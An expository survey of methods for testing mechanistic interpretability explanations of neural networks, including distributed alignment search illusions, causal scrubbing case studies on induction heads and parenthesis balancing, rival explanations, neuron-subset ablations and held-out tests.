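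Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. In the indirect object identification task, the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send a signal that makes the name movers in later layers avoid one of the names. The signal mostly encodes that name's position. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that carries the position, once in this MLP's neurons and once in the residual stream after layer 8. They then swapped activations between prompts that differ in the order of the two names. If a swap succeeds, the model should shift towards predicting the wrong name.

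| What they swapped | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP | −8% | 0% |
| One learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

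At 100%, the model on average no longer prefers either name. The learned direction in the MLP gets almost halfway to 100%, although replacing all the MLP's neurons slightly strengthens the right answer. The third row helps explain why. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron space have no effect on its output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction in those dimensions, most of its effect disappeared. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after a similar correction, and they regard it as a faithful representation of the position.

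In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. A test based on this definition can therefore reject good explanations. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but they credit the examples with advancing the field.

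The toy network gives some support to the first objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden layer makes the diagonal take over the role of the third neuron, and that the new axes include a disconnected and a dormant one. Which direction is real then depends on our choice of axes. They answer that in a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. This is a good reason to keep the distinction in transformers, but it relies on the model's own division into components.

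The MLP in GPT-2 small may instead contain two directions that both carry the position and normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because their analysis suggests that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would then have to contain such a pair. Either way, the MLP as a whole doesn't normally pass on the position, so the learned direction misrepresents its role in the circuit.

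### When a part has more effect than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a more general account of why learned directions can look better than they are. It starts from the same gradient estimate as attribution patching. If we split the change in the activation into parts at right angles to each other, the parts' estimated effects add up to the effect of swapping the whole activation. A part can have more effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output in the opposite direction.

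In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, this holds exactly. Swapping along the diagonal raises the output by 4. Swapping along the other diagonal (the first neuron minus the second) lowers it by 4, and swapping the third neuron raises it by 4. These effects add up to 4, which is also the effect of swapping all three neurons.

The usual training objective for DAS favours directions with excessive effects, because it keeps rewarding a larger effect even after the network gives the right answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied how Qwen2.5-0.5B chooses between words such as "terrible" and "great" for film reviews. In the last activation before the output, swapping a single learned direction changed the model's preference three times as much as swapping the entire activation. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8.

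They then changed only the training objective, from maximizing the effect to matching that of the full swap. Across fourteen models, this brought the learned direction's effect close to that of the full swap, so most of the excess had come from the original objective.

By this measure, the effect of Makelov and colleagues' direction in the residual stream is also inflated, since swapping it removed 140.7% of the logit difference, while swapping the whole stream removed 123.6%. The direction may still be in the right place, but its larger effect is not evidence that it is. IIA can miss this inflation because it measures only whether the answer changes. If the full swap flips every answer, a direction with three times the effect gets the same score.

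### Mappings that fit almost any algorithm

DAS restricts the mapping to a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping can be any reversible function, however complicated, then under certain assumptions it can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task.

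This is possible because two of the assumptions require that each layer preserve enough information to identify the input exactly, and that for every possible answer some activation at that layer lead to it. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then carry out the algorithm that the researcher attributes to the network. It can recover the inputs from the activations, work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and produce an activation that leads to that answer.

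The proof shows only that such a mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They replaced the rotation in DAS with a reversible neural network and returned to the task of comparing two pairs of objects. On networks with random, untrained weights, the IIA was over 80%.

They did the same for indirect object identification in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one variable, for the order of the names. The IIA reached 100% on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The two smallest models never learn the task, even with full training.

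Sutter and colleagues measured these scores on prompts they had not used to train the mapping, so testing on new prompts of the same kind was not enough to expose the problem. However, one algorithm for the object task, which copies the first object and leaves the rest of the work until the end, stayed near 50% even with the more powerful mapping. Sutter and colleagues think the mapping was still too small.

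### Restrictions and control tests

Restricting the mapping to rotations removes much of this freedom. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of a rotation rose during training at roughly the same pace as the model's own accuracy, and came close to 100% only at the end. The IIA of a large non-linear mapping was near 100% before training began and stayed there throughout.

However, the restriction is hard to justify on principle because some networks may store variables non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues intuitively favour linear mappings but admit they cannot give a formal reason. They also found that a rotation's IIA was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

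A rotation also has more freedom in a larger network. When Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks, it raised the IIA above chance when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, but not in small networks. Anyone who reports a high IIA should therefore repeat the search on an untrained model of the same size. If the untrained model scores 0.8, a score of 0.85 on the trained model is weak evidence.

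A control task measures the same freedom in the trained model. Researchers train the same kind of mapping to produce arbitrary answers, then compare its score with that of the mapping trained on the real answers. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks for probes in 2019, and CausalGym, a benchmark for intervention methods, later applied them to activation swaps.

Another control is to use prompts with new names. When Sutter and colleagues tested their non-linear mapping on names absent from its training prompts, the IIA was low. A real variable for the order of the names should work for any names, so the mapping fails this test, even though it passed on ordinary test prompts.

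The test is also stronger if the algorithm predicts more than the most likely answer, because a wrong mapping is less likely to match a set of probabilities by chance than a single yes or no. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each on sequences in which a cause influences two effects. Suppose each effect matches the cause 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, seeing one effect shifts the log-odds of the cause by ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. Two effects that agree shift the log-odds by 2.77, and two that conflict leave them unchanged. Mohammadpour and Franke report that changing the models' internal estimate of the cause altered the output probabilities as Bayes' rule predicts.

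The DAS result for the object-comparison task has held up best of those described here. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on a network of the same kind, using rotations but scoring them on held-out swaps, and found a similar pattern, with high IIA in the early layers and a substantial drop in the third. This difference between layers disappeared when they used the non-linear mapping, so even for this task, the conclusion about where the network stores the two equalities depends on the restriction to rotations.

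## Testing a whole hypothesis by resampling

An interchange intervention tests a claim about what one location in a network holds. A full explanation of a behaviour makes many such claims, and it also implies that everything it leaves out doesn't matter. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes a way to test all of these claims together. The method starts from the idea that a hypothesis about a network implies which differences between inputs each component ignores. If a component in the lamp model holds only whether the lamp is on, we should be able to replace its output on one prompt where the lamp is on with its output on any other such prompt without changing the behaviour.

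Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows in a single run, then measures how well the network still performs. The prediction is always that performance will not drop. Unlike interchange interventions, causal scrubbing includes no swaps that should change the answer.

### The recursion

A hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computation, a simpler graph of the proposed algorithm, and a mapping from each step of the algorithm to a node in the network. In Redwood's example, the network receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, node A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, node B computes whether the second is, and node D computes whether at least one of them is. Another node, C, also feeds into D, but supposedly makes no difference.

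Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is "yes".

1. The answer depends on D, so draw a random input that agrees with the reference on what D should hold. The input (1, 9, 2) qualifies, because 9 is greater than 3.
2. D depends on A and B. For A, draw an input that agrees with (1, 9, 2) on whether the first number is greater than 3, such as (2, 8, 6). For B, draw one that agrees on whether the second number is, such as (7, 4, 1). For C, take any input, such as (8, 0, 4).
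3. A supposedly uses only the first number. Keep the 2 from (2, 8, 6) and take the other two numbers from a random input, which might give (2, 3, 5). For B, keep the 4 from (7, 4, 1), which might give (6, 4, 0).
4. Run A on (2, 3, 5), B on (6, 4, 0) and C on (8, 0, 4). Compute D from their outputs and compare the network's answer with "yes".

The researcher repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the results. The reference input supplies only the right answer, so its numbers don't have to enter the network. If A also used the third number, the random replacement would sometimes change A's output, and the network would make mistakes that the hypothesis can't explain.

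The mapping doesn't specify which activation stands for "greater than 3", so, unlike distributed alignment search, the test doesn't require learning a translation. It depends only on which inputs the algorithm treats as equivalent, so it can't distinguish a node that holds a number from one that holds twice that number.

All the replacement values come from real inputs, as in resampling ablation. Redwood Research prefers this to using zero or an average because the claim that a component doesn't matter usually means that its output carries no relevant information, not that the network would work equally well without the component.

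### Loss recovered

The usual measure of performance is the loss, which is −ln(p) if the model gives the right answer a probability of p. A probability of 90% gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.61. An earlier account of the method by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, scores a hypothesis by the share of the loss it recovers:

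(L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

L_model is the loss of the intact model, and L_scrubbed is its loss after the replacements. L_shuffled is the loss after randomly reassigning the correct answers to the model's outputs. The score is 100% if the replacements leave the loss unchanged and 0% if the outputs are no longer related to the inputs. It can be negative or above 100%. Chan and colleagues warn that it means little as a fraction and intend it for comparing hypotheses.

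### Induction heads

Induction heads continue repeated text. They interest researchers partly because an earlier Anthropic study found that removing them made language models worse at learning from the prompt. In the standard account, an induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text contains "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later breaks off after "Durs". The previous-token head marks "ley" as following "urs". At the second "urs", the induction head forms a query that matches this mark, so it attends to "ley" and raises the probability that "ley" comes next.

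*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022) tests this account on a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. The researchers used attention patterns to identify one previous-token head and two induction heads. They used web texts that end after a token such as "urs", where copying what followed that token earlier tends to help predict the next one, although the real next token may differ.

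Replacing the induction heads' outputs with their outputs on an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The study treats 0.213 as 0%, instead of the loss with shuffled answers, so the percentages measure how much of the induction heads' contribution remains.

The standard account implies that a head's query and value depend only on the token at the position where the head computes them, and that its key depends only on what the previous-token head copied from one position back. The researchers replaced every other input to the query, key and value with the corresponding input from an unrelated text. They scrubbed the three separately, then together.

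| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Add the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Let queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Replace that exception with a claim about three of the heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
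| 5. Add a rule for when the previous-token head looks elsewhere | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard account is therefore seriously incomplete for this model, mainly because it is wrong about the queries. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found a similar gap using path patching.

The first refinement lets the induction heads use what the other first-layer heads typically copy, but takes the attention weights from an unrelated text. The second allows that induction heads may respond more strongly when several tokens in a row match, as "D" and "urs" do in the example.

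The third refinement scores highest but explains less than the fourth, because it exempts the previous-token head and three other heads from scrubbing. Those three heads mostly attend to copies of the current token, so at the word "Democratic" one of them attends to every earlier "Democratic". In the first layer, identical tokens supply nearly identical information, so such a head should produce the same output as if it attended only to its own position. The fourth hypothesis makes this claim and scrubs whatever the claim doesn't explain. The score falls by only five points, which is good evidence for the claim.

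The last refinement shows that a false hypothesis can improve the score. The previous-token head sometimes attends to a token other than the previous one, for instance skipping the apostrophe in "I've" to attend to "I". The researchers sorted positions into "typical" and "atypical" ones and treated all atypical positions as interchangeable. They knew the head behaves differently at different atypical positions, but the score still rose from 86% to 89%.

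The researchers used the scores to decide what to change next and ran every experiment on the same pairs of texts. The 89% therefore measures how well the final hypothesis fits these texts and isn't a held-out prediction.

### Balanced parentheses

The other case study examines a three-layer transformer, with two heads per layer, that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced, as in "(())", or unbalanced. A simple algorithm for this task reads the string from right to left and keeps a running depth, adding 1 for each ")" and subtracting 1 for each "(". The string is balanced if the depth ends at zero and never becomes negative. For example, "())(" has equal numbers of both kinds but fails because the depth drops to −1 at the first step.

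The researchers believed that the model does something close to this, using proportions instead of a running count. Head 0.0 (the first head in the first layer) computes, for each position, what proportion of the parentheses from there to the end are "(". In a balanced string, this proportion is one half at the first parenthesis and never more than one half. The MLPs turn the proportions into a pass or a fail at each position. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 then indicate whether the whole string has equal numbers of "(" and ")", and head 2.1 indicates whether any position failed the depth test.

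The model classifies random strings with 99.99% accuracy. Its loss on them is 0.0003, compared with 4.30 when the answers are shuffled.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1.0 and 2.0 report equal numbers, 2.1 reports the depth test | 0.52 | 88% |
| B: as A, but 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% |
| C: B plus how 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 0.53 | 88% |
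| D: B plus how 2.1 gets its information | 0.97 | 77% |
| E: as D, with a corrected formula for the proportions | 0.68 | 84% |
| C and E together | 1.22 | 72% |

Scrubbing supported two corrections to the original account. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 classify a string such as ")(()" as unbalanced even though it has two opening and two closing parentheses, so they must also respond to the first parenthesis. Head 0.0 gives some attention to parentheses before the current position, so the proportions it computes differ slightly from those in the original account.

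The test also left parts of the mechanism unexplained. Head 2.0 recognises many strings that fail only the depth test, although the hypothesis assigns that role to head 2.1. The researchers had some evidence that head 2.0 receives this information from head 1.1, by a route that their hypothesis treats as irrelevant.

The scores support the details of a hypothesis less strongly than they seem to. To check whether hypothesis C needed head 0.0, the researchers gave that head a random input, and the score fell only from 88% to 84%. So only about four percentage points depend on the claim about what head 0.0 passes on.

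The zero point is also very low. Shuffling a confident model's answers produces a much larger loss than always giving the base rate would, because each confident mistake adds a lot to the loss. About 26% of the test strings are balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.57. It would recover 87% of the loss by the formula above, compared with 72% for the most detailed hypothesis.

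The researchers later acknowledged that they should have reported this comparison. They still consider the 72% meaningful, because the scrubbed model remains very confident and is therefore penalized more for its errors than a cautious guesser would be. They expect adjusting its confidence would make it much better than the constant guess. The accuracy figures partly support this view, since the scrubbed model classifies 82% of strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right for 74%.

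### Errors that cancel

A hypothesis can also score well because it contains two errors that cancel out. Suppose some heads add 3 to the logit of the right answer and others subtract 1, for a net increase of 2. A hypothesis that leaves out a third of the positive contribution and all of the negative one also gives a net increase of 2. Redwood Research says the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit could be missed this way.

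Errors can also cancel because scrubbing draws values independently. Suppose two heads each add irrelevant noise of +1 or −1 to a logit, and their signs always match. Their combined noise is +2 or −2, with a variance of 4. If a hypothesis allows us to draw the two outputs from different inputs, the noise cancels half of the time and the variance falls to 2. The scrubbed model may do better because scrubbing removed a harmful correlation that was not part of the hypothesis.

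This probably happened with the parenthesis model. The researchers made hypothesis D more specific by splitting head 2.1's input into parts and drawing each part from a different string. More specific hypotheses allow more replacements, so they normally score lower, but this time the score rose from 77% to 84%. The researchers concluded that mixing the parts had obscured signs of imbalance that their hypothesis didn't account for, and that the improvement was not legitimate.

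Redwood Research proposes handling such cases by adding an adversary, who may make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the result most. In the first example, the adversary could point out the negative heads. In the parenthesis model, the adversary could insist on drawing all the parts from the same string, which the more specific hypothesis also allows, and the score would return to 77%. More generally, Redwood Research regards an explanation as an argument that later arguments may overturn, unlike a proof. Adding an adversary is sensible, but a good score would then depend on how thoroughly the adversary had searched.

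### Vague claims and limited data

An adversary who can only add detail is also the natural remedy for a hypothesis that claims too little. For example, one hypothesis says only that the parenthesis model's output represents whether the string is balanced. Under it, we may swap outputs only between strings with the same right answer. These swaps leave the average loss unchanged, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss while explaining nothing about the model's interior. Researchers therefore have to judge a score together with how much the hypothesis claims. Chan and colleagues prefer more specific explanations, other things being equal, but they don't offer a measure of specificity.

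Causal scrubbing also can't show which of two properties a component represents if the two always occur together in the chosen inputs. If they usually occur together, mistaking one for the other lowers the score only a little. Hypothesis A scored 88% even though it left out the check on the first parenthesis, and the researchers noted that they couldn't have discovered the omission from the score.

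Some hypotheses also require replacements that the data can't supply. If a component supposedly depends on a particular first name at three positions and a particular surname at three others, the dataset may contain only one such text. Continuous quantities cause a similar problem, because the method swaps values only between inputs that agree exactly on the quantity.

Both case studies used inputs on which the behaviour was relatively easy to explain. The induction study reports lower scores when it includes all tokens, and the parenthesis study left out the harder training strings, on which the model often fails.

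### Whether the bar is too high

An early commenter on Redwood Research's post liked the method but worried that it sets the bar too high for a legitimate circuit. The most detailed hypothesis about the parenthesis model shows why. It draws on up to 51 different strings in a single run, 42 of them for head 2.1 alone, and one false sign of imbalance can be enough to make that head report a failure. If 2% of the replacement values carried such a sign, the chance of at least one among 40 positions would be

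1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.55

A claim that is correct for 98% of individual values could then fail on more than half of the balanced strings. A low score shows that something is missing, but the missing part may be small.

Redwood Research admits an inconsistency. The method is as strict as possible about which replacements it allows, but researchers accept hypotheses that lose some performance. A more lenient version would let a hypothesis make some replacements more likely than others, so a component could receive a value from an input that is only approximately equivalent. The researchers experimented with this version but hadn't resolved several conceptual problems, such as how to combine two hypotheses.

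Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, took the low scores to mean that the explanations were poor. In a later review of Redwood Research's post, he wrote that the negative results had led Redwood to stop working on interpretability.

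## Rival explanations and tests on new interventions

When an explanation does well on a test such as causal scrubbing, rival explanations may do equally well. Nobody can list every possible explanation of a language model's behaviour, but a computer can list a great many for a very small network. Counting the ones that pass shows how weak some of the usual tests are.

### Thousands of explanations for XOR

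In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched for explanations both by finding a circuit and then interpreting its neurons, and by starting from an algorithm and looking for places in the network that hold its variables.

For the first search, they ran every possible subnetwork with all other neurons and connections removed. They found 85 that compute XOR perfectly, and tried to read each neuron in them as a logic gate. Suppose a neuron adds the two inputs, so its value is 0 for the inputs 00, 1 for 01 and 10, and 2 for 11. The neuron computes OR if we count any value above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we count only values above 1.5. Some readings fail because a neuron in the next layer then fits no gate. Even so, the 85 circuits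 had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

For the second search, they took two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates and used interchange interventions to test where the network might hold the intermediate results. They found 159 mappings for which every swap gave the predicted output, including some for each algorithm.

The 159 mappings are the more worrying result, because interchange interventions are supposed to distinguish rival algorithms. However, XOR has only four inputs, which make 16 ordered pairs of base and source, so a false mapping has far fewer chances to fail here than in a language model.

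Wider networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow them to one either.

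Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. This gives some hope that language models, which do many things with the same components, also have fewer. But size and realistic data don't eliminate rival explanations by themselves. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers alone.

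### When two explanations are one

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms or different places in the network. This may overstate the disagreement. If one layer computes a variable and the next layer passes it on, the variable has two correct locations, and swapping its value at either one will succeed.

It is more useful to ask whether two explanations ever predict different results. If they predict the same result for every input and intervention in their scope, no experiment within that scope can tell them apart. Méloux and colleagues compare such explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which refer to different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. If two explanations predict different results for even one intervention, as the two accounts of the lamp model do, researchers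 can run that intervention to tell them apart.

The same question arises for circuits. Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and has to continue with "D". They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the models' training data, and added a control sample. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

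The models appeared to process rare and common tokens with the same computation, although circuits from different bands had different edges and those for rare tokens were larger. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits also helped with tokens from other bands. In all but the smallest model, the edges that most bands shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal values between runs on rare and common tokens also gave the results expected if the models used the same computation for both.

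A failure to find a difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from memory. Ablations confirmed that six of these transformers used different groups of components for the two rules, and the researchers' tests detected the difference. The main experiment could still have missed differences in accuracy smaller than about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. It also didn't examine whether the mechanisms differ between token positions.

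Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. They call two algorithms equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate equivalence, they make a variant of each model by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't change its algorithm. They then check whether a linear transformation can match each model's activations more accurately to those of its own variant or to those of the other model.

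If the algorithms are equivalent, each comparison should come out either way about half of the time. Each round makes two comparisons, one for each model. After n rounds, let s be the number of comparisons in which a model was closer to its own variant. The score is

1 − |s/n − 1|

The score is 1 if half of the comparisons favour the variant (s/n = 1) and 0 if all of them do (s/n = 2).

Sun and Toneva first tried this on transformers they had programmed to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six algorithms sort the list, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. The measure therefore also reflects how different two algorithms are.

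They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium share one circuit and that Pythia models share another. The scores agreed with those findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. But models in the same family also share training data and most of their design, which might explain why their activations are similar. The score compares activations, so a high value is a reason to test one model's explanation on the other by intervention, but it does not replace that test.

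### Every subset of twelve neurons

Researchers often support an explanation by removing a group of neurons and showing that the model's answer changes. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published an essay that IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* describes as a challenge to the view of AI as a black box. In one of its demonstrations, the language model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, with "Scar", the film's villain. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons related to the film, the model answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91.

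In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asks how many neurons such a demonstration needs and whether others would work equally well. This is a small, single-author preprint from November 2026. Yavuz tested different neurons in much smaller models, so the results neither repeat nor refute Goodfire's. The study's advantage is that Yavuz measured the effect of every subset of a group of 12 neurons, 4,096 (2¹²) in total.

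The first experiment used ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". In Qwen3-0.6B, Yavuz chose the 12 neurons for each question mostly by how much zero ablation affected the answer. Zeroing all 12 reduced the logit difference between the two answers by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The neurons' separate effects summed almost exactly to their combined effect. Zeroing the group also reduced the logit difference on reworded questions, and reduced it by 24% on ten new questions.

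Yavuz found no evidence that these neurons carry the answer or anything else specific to a question. Giving them their values from other capital questions hardly moved the logit difference, even when the right answer to the other question had the opposite letter. The neurons have nearly the same activations on every question. A typical activation is about 2.5 in size and differs by only about 0.12 from that neuron's average on the other questions. The model relies on this almost constant signal, and zeroing it does damage.

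The random control shows only that these neurons matter more than others, so it could not have revealed this. Resampling directly tests whether their values carry information about the question.

### From Scar to Simba

The second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" A model can first work out that the main character is Simba, then that Scar killed his father. Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and copied the activations of 12 selected neurons at the last token into a run on the full question. The copied values should push the answer from "Scar" towards "Simba". An answer counts as flipped if the model gives "Simba" a higher logit than "Scar".

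| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by the selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fewest neurons that flip the Lion King answer | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Questions that two non-overlapping subsets can each flip | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Typical share of the logit difference removed, own question | 152% | 189% | 182% |
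| Same neurons, other questions | 18% | 9% | 11% |

The full group of 12 neurons was rarely necessary. In 17 of the 28 cases where it flipped the answer, it contained two non-overlapping subsets that could each flip the answer.

Simple addition can produce these subsets, even though they sound like rival explanations. Suppose six neurons each lower the logit difference by 0.8. If the difference starts at 2, any three of them flip the answer, so the first three and the last three are two separate sufficient groups. If it starts at 3, flipping the answer takes four neurons, and any two groups of four out of six overlap. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, so whether separate sufficient groups exist depends here on the starting difference.

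Yavuz's results fit this picture. The sum of the neurons' individual effects, scaled down, predicted the subsets' effects fairly well. Separate sufficient subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the logit difference started below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 where it started higher. Yavuz chose that cut-off after looking at some of the data, so the exact split means little. Yavuz also identified the separate subsets from logits, without checking what text the model would then write.

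The last two rows of the table are more informative about what the neurons do. If a group held "the answer to the first step" in general, it should also work on other questions when it receives activations from their first steps. It worked well on reworded versions of its own question but had little effect on other questions. The group therefore seems tied to particular content rather than to a general step in a two-step algorithm.

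The 12 activations still removed between 85% and 92% of the logit difference when Yavuz took them from the full version of an unrelated question, so roughly half of the effect may come from disrupting the right answer rather than from supplying "Simba". All these results are rough estimates from at most 11 questions per model, with one random group as the control for each question.

### How severe a held-out test is

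A held-out test is severe if a false explanation would probably fail it. The capital-city neurons passed a test on new questions, so testing on new questions alone was not severe enough to expose the problem. The table lists six kinds of held-out test, roughly from mildest to most severe, with an example of each for the lamp model.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompts of the same form | Replace Ann and Bob with other names |
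| The form of the prompt | Mention Bob's action before Ann's |
| The type of ablation | Use resampling if earlier tests used averages |
| The component | Swap N's output if earlier tests changed only M's |
| The training seed | Train the model again and repeat the swaps |
| A predicted failure | Add a third person and predict that the model ignores them |

Testing an explanation on new prompts of the same form mainly catches explanations that fit accidents of the original sample. An explanation should at least pass this test, but even the non-linear mappings that fitted untrained models did. Searching for the prompts where the explanation does worst is a harder test. Makou and colleagues report that Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that the IOI circuit can fail systematically on ordinary, harmless inputs. An average over random prompts can easily hide such failures.

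### New prompt forms

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, provide the most extensive evidence on new prompt forms. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, including seven variants of IOI. The variants differ in complexity (two people or three, for instance), grammar (active or passive), or subject matter. For each variant, they found a circuit with EAP-IG on 600 prompts. They then tested whether that circuit was as faithful on another variant's prompts as the other variant's own circuit.

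| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The table counts pairs of variants across three language models. Entity binding means remembering which object is in which box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

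A circuit from one IOI prompt form often fails on another, but this doesn't always mean that the model uses a different mechanism. If only one of two circuits transfers, one mechanism may contain the other, for instance because one form of the task needs an extra step. Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers as the strongest evidence for different mechanisms. They counted any loss of faithfulness beyond chance variation in the test prompts as a failure, so some failures may be small. This criterion doesn't account for chance variation in the circuit search, which Makou and colleagues found to be large when they repeated ACDC runs.

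A circuit with high faithfulness can still contain more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and entity-binding prompts in equal numbers and searched for a single circuit. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the one found on entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. About 98% of the mixed circuit's edges also appeared in at least one of these single-task circuits, so the search had apparently combined two mechanisms.

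Different circuits may carry out the same mechanism, as in the copying task. A circuit may also contain several mechanisms. In both studies, testing each circuit on the other's inputs was more informative than comparing their edges or looking at their original scores.

### New ablations, components and seeds

Changing the type of ablation is often a stricter test of an explanation than changing the prompts, because the explanation has to be right about why a component matters. Zero-ablating the capital-city neurons had an effect on many questions, but switching to resampling removed the evidence that they carried the answer.

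Intervening on components that earlier experiments left untouched tests whether an explanation omits anything important, since it usually leaves out most of the network. These interventions can reveal overlooked routes, such as the one between two heads in Redwood's parenthesis model. Swapping the values of components inside a circuit can also be a severe test if researchers first use the explanation to predict the result.

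Retraining a network from new seeds tests the broader claim that this kind of training generally produces the same algorithm. If a retrained network works differently, that claim fails, but the explanation of the original network may still be correct. In one such test, nearly all the routes in Darade and Thorat's base-digit circuits recurred across training seeds.

Predicting a failure can be the most severe test, because an account that only restates the task would predict that the model always answers correctly. For example, Elhage and colleagues' account of one-layer models implies that they will make "keep … in bay" errors. Researchers can also predict that a model will fail after damage, and a wrong prediction of this kind led Wang and colleagues to discover the IOI circuit's backup heads.

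This order is only approximate. A new prompt form that changes one word may be easier to handle than an unusual prompt of the old form. A test's value depends on whether the rival explanations under consideration predict a different result.

### How many interventions are enough

Researchers also need a set criterion for deciding whether a circuit has passed, rather than an impression that its score looks high. Formal hypothesis tests can provide one. Makou and colleagues cite such tests by Shi and colleagues (2024), and work by de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, as evidence that many published circuits fail when strictly tested for both sufficiency and necessity.

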